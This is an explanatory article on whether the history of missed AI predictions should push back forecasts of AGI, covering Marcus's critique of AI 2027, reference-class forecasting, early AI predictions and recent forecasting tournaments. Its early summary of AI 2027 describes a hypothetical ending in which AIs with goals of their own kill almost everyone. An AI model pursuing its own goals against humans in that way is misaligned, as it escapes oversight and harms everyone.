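# Missed deadlines as evidence in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

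## The charge that AI forecasters ignored a history of delays

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and most of the predicted dates that have passed were wrong. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Forecasters define it differently, however, so a predicted date means little without its definition. In May 2025, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus used the record of missed dates to argue against the most talked-about AI forecast of that year. Marcus is an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry's promises.

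A month earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published the forecast in question, *AI 2027*, which follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month. In mid-2025 its AI agents bungle simple errands. By early 2027 they come close to automating all of the company's programming, and OpenBrain sets them to work on AI research, where each generation helps to build a better one. By the end of that year they surpass the best humans at every cognitive task. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AIs that have acquired goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and its AIs remain loyal to it.

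Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, used to work at OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it readable. They offered it as a forecast as well as a story, and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". In *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described Lifland as a superforecaster who ranked first on a forecasting platform run by the research institute RAND. Superforecasters are people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. The team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median forecasts, meaning the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were somewhat later.

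Marcus liked the aim of shaking people into action but disliked nearly everything else. He called the scenario a work of fiction and complained that it did not explain how each AI system gives rise to the next or assign probabilities to the steps. He supplied some himself as an illustration. If the story needs eight independent things to happen, and each has a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 4 in 100 billion.

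That calculation proves less than it seems to. The steps are not independent, because if AI agents already speed up AI research, the next advance is more likely. The product is also the chance of the whole scenario, including the human-like creatures that the AIs keep as pets, which is very different from the chance of AGI by some date. Lifland drew the same distinction in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, saying that the authors tried to get the large points right and knew that many of the details they added were individually unlikely.

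One of Marcus's complaints does not depend on the scenario's details. He wrote that the team had taken no account of the field's "immense history of broken promises and delays", and he called this omission "inexcusable" for people who call themselves forecasters. He expected the scenario to be off "by years if not decades".

### Forecasting from the plan and forecasting from the record

The complaint draws on a distinction between two ways of forecasting. Suppose a couple wants a new kitchen. Their builder lists the jobs, estimates how many weeks each will take, adds them up and quotes three months. This is the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes of the case at hand. The couple could instead take the outside view, which means forecasting from how comparable cases turned out. They could start from a survey of American homeowners by the home-design company Houzz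 (2026), which found that kitchen projects in 2025 averaged 5.8 months of construction, after 9.5 months of planning.

The kitchens in the survey are the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable to the one being forecast. A base rate is how often something happened in that class. In the same survey, 37% of renovating homeowners went over budget, 35% met their budget and 3% came in under. The remaining quarter never set one. So the base rate of overspending among those who set a budget was about one half.

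If their cabinets are already in the garage, the couple can reasonably expect to finish sooner than average. They may also doubt that the average fits their project, since it covers light refits as well as gutted rooms. The 5.8-month figure measures how long kitchens take, so to learn how late they run, the couple would also need to know how long the other builders had promised the work would take.

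The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, tells how he and Amos Tversky came to the distinction. In the 1970s he was leading a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average, and it finished the book eight years later.

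Kahneman calls the closeness of that match a fluke and does not base his argument on it. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and that the forecaster adjusts from there. Fox's own guess is more relevant to the dispute about AI. He had known the history all along but had not connected it to the project in front of him, and his written guess was still around two years. A forecaster can therefore be well informed about past delays and still be open to Marcus's complaint.

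Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 paper, *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, traced over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, "which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". A month-by-month scenario is a very clear example of the inside view.

There is some evidence that the outside view helps. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by American intelligence services, trained its volunteers and asked them to record which parts of the training they used for each prediction. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, predictions that drew on comparison classes, another name for reference classes, tended to be more accurate. This is a correlation, and it comes from questions that would be resolved fairly soon, many of which had plenty of precedents. AGI has no precedent, so an outside-view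 forecast of its arrival depends on which cases the forecaster puts in the class.

### Seventy years, missed dates and late products

The phrase "broken promises and delays" could describe at least three different records, and a forecaster would have to correct for each one differently.

Some seventy years of research have not produced AGI, and that would be true even if nobody had ever predicted a date. A forecaster can treat each past year as a failed attempt and lower the estimated chance of success in the next year. This gives a yearly probability, not a number of years to add to someone's predicted date. It also assumes that the years are alike, so if research methods have recently improved a great deal, a forecaster has reason to ignore most of the earlier years. Fox could estimate a typical duration because some of his teams had finished, but the search for AGI is a single unfinished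 project, so it doesn't provide one.

Published dates for AGI that have passed without its arrival are evidence about forecasters and a reason to trust new forecasts less. How much less depends on how similar today's forecasters are to the earlier ones. The old misses count heavily against the new dates if both groups work from hunches, but less if the new forecasters extrapolate measurements that nobody had in 1965. Trusting a forecast less also may not always be a reason to expect AGI later. Similarly, learning that a thermometer is unreliable isn't a reason to think the room is colder than it reads, unless it is known to read too warm. The missed dates alone don't establish that forecasters tend to predict AGI too early, because until AGI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be shown to be wrong.

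The missed dates also overlap as evidence with the seventy years without AGI, because each date was missed when AGI had not arrived by then. A forecaster who lowers the yearly odds of AGI because of the long wait, and then moves the forecast later again for each missed date, counts much of the same evidence twice.

Other missed deadlines involve products and features that companies promised by a certain time and delivered late or only in part. All three of Marcus's examples are of this kind: chatbots that would stop making things up, driverless cars, and Google's telephone assistant Duplex. None is a forecast of AGI. Many late products eventually arrive, so a forecaster can measure how late they were. The usual measure is the delay ratio, which is the time a product took divided by the time promised. The forecaster can then multiply new promises by that ratio. If past products took twice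 as long as promised, the ratio is 2, and a product promised in three years would be expected in six. Products that never arrive have no ratio, so averaging only the finished ones understates the problem.

Psychologists have a well-studied explanation for late projects, called the planning fallacy. Buehler and colleagues (1994) describe it as the habit of trusting that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. They cite the builders of the Channel Tunnel, who had predicted trains between London and Paris in June 1993 at a cost of £4.9 billion. By the time of the paper, the expected opening had slipped by less than a year, to May 1994, but the expected cost had more than doubled, to at least £10 billion. A project can therefore go badly wrong on one measure and only mildly wrong on another.

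The planning fallacy applies better to a company announcing its own product than to *AI 2027*. It concerns people's predictions about their own tasks, and when people predict how long somebody else will take, they tend to guess too long. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were predicting what other people's companies would do, so multiplying their timeline as one might a builder's estimate needs a separate justification. The sources they cited partly provide one. *AI 2027* opens by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all of whom had predicted AGI within five years. Those three were predicting their own companies' work, so the record of late products applies to the forecast insofar as it relied on them.

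### Whether the history counts, and by how much

Marcus makes two separate claims, that a forecaster must take the history of delays into account and that doing so makes the forecast date much later. A team could work through every missed deadline since the 1950s and then push its median back by only six months. Nobody could accuse that team of ignoring the history, but Marcus would still think its date absurd.

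Four years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published a view on whether the history should count at all. His 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, opens with someone arguing that only the outside view can help in thinking about AGI takeoff, since no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo replies that this is backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many takeoffs to learn from. He still valued the method ("I love reference classes!" he wrote) but objected to the phrase "outside view", which people around him were using for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and plain distrust of anything that sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses involved a reference class.

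In one of the essay's examples of clearer speech, a forecaster says that things generally take longer than people expect, doubles their estimate to allow for this, and admits that they ought to look for data on how large the correction should be.

By that standard, Marcus's three late products are an analogy, Kokotajlo's word for a comparison based on few cases and looser similarities. To turn them into a base rate, someone would also have to count the AI products that arrived on time or early. This doesn't answer the charge, since a forecaster could have done that count. But "years if not decades" is Marcus's judgment, and he doesn't derive it from a count of past cases.

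How much a record of delays should change a forecast depends on how similar the past cases are to one another and how much the forecaster knows about the current one. Fox's teams were few but very similar, and every one that finished took at least seven years, which was enough to outweigh a guess of two. For AI, people give three main answers. Marcus argues that the history should lengthen forecasts substantially. Others accept that it counts but think it is too weak, or too mixed, to change a forecast much once the forecaster has looked at what current systems can do. A third group thinks forecasters should correct for recent errors, many of which were underestimates of how fast AI would improve.

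Each of them can cite evidence from the last two years. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours recounts that the forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved back from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. When the *AI 2027* team's own forecasts moved later too, Marcus took it as vindication in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Then in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used new estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they all now expected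 an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

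## Missed AI deadlines from the 1950s to the driverless car

The history of broken promises that Marcus called immense includes fairly few about human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions that two researchers had collected from literature going back to 1950. Only 15 of the dates had passed. Most of those 15 predictions came from the field's early decades, and critics of AI forecasting still quote a handful of them. Marcus used one, by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in an essay in Fortune (2024).

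### Simon, Good and Minsky

Luke Muehlhauser tracked down many of the early forecasts in their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether past hype was a reason to discount new predictions. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the study as short and incomplete. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched the field, and 1973.

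In a 1957 talk, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. Chess took forty years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as the course page *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* notes. Some of Simon's contemporaries believed that working out how to play great chess would mean working out the core of human thought, which helps explain why they expected everything else to follow quickly. Simon also said that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems the human mind can handle, but he gave no date beyond "in a visible future", so nobody can say when that prediction became late.

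The mathematician I. J. Good forecast advanced AI several times, so his dates show how an early optimist adjusted. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would start solving the hardest problems in science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Although Good was not describing exactly the same machine each time, he pushed his date back by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970, and his last range ended in 2004.

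Minsky's predictions are harder to score. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but the prediction wasn't wrong, because he said only that it might happen. The line that Marcus quoted is from 1967, when Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He missed that deadline whether a generation is twenty years or thirty-five.

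Simon's most quoted forecast, from 1960, is that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate it by leaving out the context. Simon went on to list work in which people would keep an advantage, including manual jobs in rough surroundings, face-to-face services, and problem solving that does not follow a set procedure.

Simon was applying the economists' principle of comparative advantage, which holds that people should specialise in whatever they are relatively good at, even if someone else is better at everything. He introduced the twenty-year claim with the word "technologically" and the list of human jobs with "economically". In context, his picture of 1980 is less startling than the quotation alone, because people would still be working, but he did not clearly take back the claim about what machines would be able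 to do.

Some in the field disagreed with these men. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, and John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked him, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a critique of the field's methods that Muehlhauser found largely correct fifty years later.

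Muehlhauser also asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have joined the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to them, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than forty hours. He admits that he cannot know this, because he already knew the outcome when he read Dreyfus.

Most early AI papers gave no date. Muehlhauser suggests that people who doubted AI would come soon may have had less reason to write down their expectations. If so, a list of published dates makes the field look more optimistic than it was.

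### A disputed quotation and a survey

The shortest forecast from those years may not be genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

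Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a 1990s interview called it made up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, though the team had never shown him a demonstration. The article also misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach wrote that Shakey could roam the moon for months at a time, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

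Minsky may well have expected AGI soon in 1970, but the three-to-eight-year figure is poor evidence of it. He later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, after optimism about AI had gone out of fashion, so it doesn't show that he was cautious in 1970.

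Two years after the article, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll that asked, among other things, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser's figures, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the results, but the research group AI Impacts notes in *Michie Survey* that he explained little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

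Those periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so nearly three in five respondents were too early. The largest group, who expected it to take more than 50 years, were right. This is a much better result than the famous quotations suggest.

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) compares a 1972 survey with later ones. The median answer in 1972 was fifty years, while the medians in almost all later surveys were thirty to forty. The 1972 respondents seem to have had only about five answers to choose from, so someone who expected a 35-year wait may have rounded up to 50. Even so, Grace sees no sign that they were much more optimistic than researchers in her own day. She also notes that sixty-three people answered the question in 1972, while the database that Armstrong and Sotala used holds only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

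Armstrong and Sotala treated each survey as a single prediction, using the median answer, so the whole 1972 poll has the same weight in their count as Darrach's entry.

People who volunteer a forecast in public may also differ from people who answer a questionnaire. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the database, compares seven surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people. About half of the surveys gave dates something like a decade later than the statements, and the others roughly matched them. AI Impacts had expected such a gap, because people with surprising views are keener to announce them.

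### The quiet years and the expert systems

By the mid-1970s most AI researchers had noticed how hard the problem was. The American defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding around 1973, and the British government ended support at all but two universities after a critical report by James Lighthill. Historians disagree about how severe the downturn was, and Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 a boom. But Muehlhauser's sources agree that researchers had grown wary of promising human-level AI. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the database contains only three forecasts of human-level AI by individuals, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's.

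Investors returned to AI in the early 1980s to fund expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the United States and Britain funded their own programmes in response.

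Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the 1980s mostly involved a mistake about how widely companies could sell narrow programs, although he calls the evidence mixed. Other accounts of AI's cycles often treat the boom as a repeat of the earlier mistake of expecting AGI too soon. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with talk of a breakthrough on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, then described how much trouble researchers were having with very simple programs. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned younger ones that expectations had risen too high. If Muehlhauser is right, the disappointments of the 1980s should be grouped with late products rather than with missed dates for AGI.

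### How Armstrong and Sotala counted

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned the database. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI for it. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and many others addressed different questions, such as whether AI is possible at all.

The 95 came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year:

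- If the forecaster had given a year with a 50% chance, he used that year.
- For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so that "2020 to 2041" would become 2030.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If someone had predicted only a partial AI, or only a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. There were few such cases, and about as many of one kind as of the other.

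Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgement about whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts points out that this method could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though forecasters probably mean much the same by both. When the group instead recorded the first year by which each forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not, the median date in its cleaned-up data was 2037. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 for the same data.

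Either way, about half of the predicted dates are still in the future, though more AGI predictions have now failed than the 15 that Armstrong and Sotala had.

The two researchers used the dates to test two popular beliefs. One is that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. This was the most common range, which gives the belief some support, but it fits only about one prediction in three. The rest were so scattered that gaps of fifty years between two experts were common, and seven forecasters chose dates after 2100.

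The other belief is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later tested whether older forecasters expect a shorter wait for AI than younger ones do, as the law implies. The correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, which is practically zero.

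Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at them. According to research they cite, experts develop good judgment when they get quick, frequent feedback, and someone who predicts AGI may wait a whole career to find out whether they were right. They also distinguish between work that needs only time and money, which people can schedule fairly well, and work that needs a new idea, which they mostly can't. Many forecasts in the database treated AI as the first kind by assuming it would arrive once computers reached a certain speed, often without giving a reason to think that no new ideas were needed.

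Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead each forecaster had placed AI, and found that the 15 failed predictions looked much like the others. They took this as a sign that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as earlier ones, and advised becoming far less certain about any AI date.

### Errors in the count

Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing. Four years later, Grace (2016) found an error in this comparison, described in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. Grace could find no column in their spreadsheet that separated the two groups. They had instead used a column recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Sixty-two predictions had that label, the same as the number of supposed experts.

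The label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, was among the non-experts, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Grace found only about ten obviously misclassified entries, but she thought they were enough to make the comparison worthless as evidence about expertise.

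Armstrong compared the predictions again, using occupational categories that AI Impacts had assigned. AI Impacts used "AGI researchers" to mean people working specifically on general AI.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

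Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and "everyone else" is only a handful of people. But the groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers chose the 10-to-25-year range twice as often as other AI researchers. Among predictions made since 2000, their median date was 2033, compared with 2051 for the others. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that either group knows more.

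Sotala (2016) accepted the correction on his blog and said he was embarrassed by the mistake, but glad that publishing the data had allowed Grace to find it. He maintained that AI experts are still poor at predicting dates, because they disagree widely, many of their past predictions have failed, and the task gives them little chance to learn. Combined, the figures of 21 in 62 and 13 in 33 still support a weaker claim, that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, whoever made them.

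The argument from the 15 failures has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with a simplified case. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one forecaster says AI is ten years away, another says twenty and a third says thirty. By the end of 2010, all three forecasts from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Ten-year forecasts make up half of these six failures but only a third of all the forecasts. Short forecasts fail sooner, so they will be overrepresented among the failures even if forecasters' habits haven't changed.

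Armstrong and Sotala found that the failed predictions look the same as the full set. If so, forecasters' habits probably did change, and the resemblance doesn't show that recent forecasters are repeating old errors. A better test is to compare early predictions with late ones. AI Impacts found that predictions made before 2000 and those made since placed AI a similar number of years ahead. This counts somewhat against the recent forecasters, since their new information seems to have made little difference.

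The oldest predictions were unusually optimistic. After AI Impacts removed duplicates, surveys and entries that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, it had 65. Six dated from before 1980, and all six expected AI in less than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1.6%. This fits Muehlhauser's dating of the hype, but six people is a small sample compared with the 63 who answered the 1972 survey.

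Muehlhauser went through the same 65 forecasts to see who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews by one man, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. Together these three groups account for 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70%.

The people who collected the forecasts moved in the same circles. MIRI commissioned the database and created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the mailing-list futurists, co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser found several forecasts that the collectors had missed, and he suspects that people with other contacts, in machine learning for example, might have produced quite a different list. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the database.

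### Hallucinations, Duplex and the driverless car

Marcus's three late products come from outside this literature, and only one of them is easy to trace to a person and a date.

He wrote in May 2025 that "we were told" in 2023 that hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact, would be solved in a matter of months. Chatbots were still hallucinating when he wrote, so anyone who promised this was wrong. But he didn't say who had made the promise, so we can't tell whether it was a company's commitment or one enthusiast's remark, or what "solved" was supposed to mean.

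Google introduced Duplex in 2018 as a system for "Accomplishing Real-World Tasks Over the Phone". Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted at the time that it would do what Google advertised. In 2025 Marcus described it as mostly forgotten and said that it "still hasn't fully materialized", which suggests that some of it did. Duplex may be a good example of a demonstration that impressed people more than the product did, but Marcus mentions no deadline, so we can't calculate how late it is.

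In 2025 Marcus wrote that we were told in 2012 that we would all have driverless cars by 2017. He did not say there who had made the promise, but in the *Fortune* essay he attributed it to Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder. Brin was speaking in September 2012, when California's governor visited Google to sign a bill that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads. Mountain View Voice (2012) quotes him as saying, "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people would be able to experience the technology. He said that Google employees would test the cars within the next year and that the general public would get them "several years after that". According to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012), he predicted that they would be commercially available within a decade.

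The remark about one hand supports Marcus's date of 2017. Neither report has Brin promising a car for everybody, the part of the promise that looks most absurd today. Google arguably met the deadline in the ten-year version, since Waymo, which grew out of its project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

By September 2026 Waymo was running in 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Sixteen months earlier, Marcus had put the worldwide total for driverless cars at about 10 cities out of 20,000. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, or about 357,000 a week, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen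 Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco but only a few dozen in Denver.

Waymo is also expensive to run. The division of Alphabet that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In November, Alphabet took Waymo's driverless cars off motorways (*Alphabet setzt den Betrieb von fahrerlosen Autos der Tochter Waymo auf Autobahnen*, 2026). Nine years after Marcus's deadline, driverless taxis operate in San Francisco but are still unavailable to most people in the world.

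## How recent AI forecasts compare with events

Forecasts of AGI can take decades to test, but a forecast of an AI's exam score next year can be checked soon, and it may prove too low as well as too high. Since 2016, several groups have collected short-range forecasts about AI and compared them with what happened. Forecasters have mostly underestimated test scores, progress in mathematics and company revenue, especially since 2021. They have been more accurate about the wider economy, where most expected little change so soon. Some overestimated what robots would be able to do.

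### From 2016 to the eve of ChatGPT

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when AI would pass 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a history essay for a high-school class. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the median answers after ChatGPT came out. The researchers had been too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about another six. Their median answer for the history essay was 2023, which was also when AI managed it, in Alexander's judgment. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, AI had improved more slowly than the researchers expected at robotics and games, and faster at language and programming.

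Three years later Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, some due within six months and others in more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto 2023) compared those answers with the site's combined forecasts, each of which spreads its probability over a range of possible values. The true values fell evenly across these ranges, with about as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth, so the forecasts showed no overall bias toward high or low values.

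But two opposite errors had cancelled out. Scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) were higher than Metaculus expected, while the figures for computing power and research papers were lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, ended slightly below the forecasts, but the difference could be due to chance. Prieto doubts that all of the overestimates matter, because the ranking of the world's top supercomputers mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend on when conferences take place.

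The benchmark misses soon got much bigger. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind that included a question about MATH, a set of competition problems for strong high-school students. According to Planned Obsolescence, superforecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022 and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, they expected 57% and the best model got 68%.

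Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. A year later he predicted scores for mid-2023, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges, close to the middle. Armstrong and Sotala had argued that people who predict AGI get too little feedback to improve. Steinhardt got feedback within a year, and it seems to have improved his forecasts.

Grace repeated her survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and 740 researchers, most of whom had not taken part before. When Alexander graded it, nine milestones had come sooner than the median answer, and the researchers had given eight of those less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Three of the nine had happened before the survey went out. None of the milestones could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024.

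The best test is the five milestones that ChatGPT passed about three months after the 2022 survey closed, which the researchers' median answers had put four to ten years away. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real estimate and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable, so that "six years away" in 2016 was still "six years away" in 2022. The predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys, halfway between the zero years expected if respondents had kept to the same dates and the six expected if they had repeated the same number of years. If Alexander is right, some of the accuracy in 2016 was luck. The researchers also gave very different dates for AGI depending on the wording. In 2016 they expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but machines that could take over every occupation only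 by 2138.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. Over four months, 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, predicted events related to threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive written reasons, and put participants in teams to discuss both (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

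By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The experts in the table are those who specialised in the subject.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
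| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One unlikely result would prove little, because things with a 9% chance happen fairly often. Four together are harder to explain as bad luck, although they aren't independent. The same general improvement in language models raised all of the scores, so anyone who underestimated it was likely to get every question wrong.

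The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. So their caution about AI didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technology.

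Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The institute also found practically no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. These results therefore give little help in choosing whom to believe about the long-term questions. The superforecasters had given a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The AI experts gave a 9% chance, but only five of them answered.

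### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the year's AI progress, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Most respondents had some experience in AI but were early in their careers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a sceptic might suspect them of overestimating AI progress.

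| Benchmark | Earlier best | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Their forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench and too low for the other two. On FrontierMath they had a smaller rise to predict than the table suggests, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the best score to 24%, and the organisers added that figure some weeks after the survey opened.

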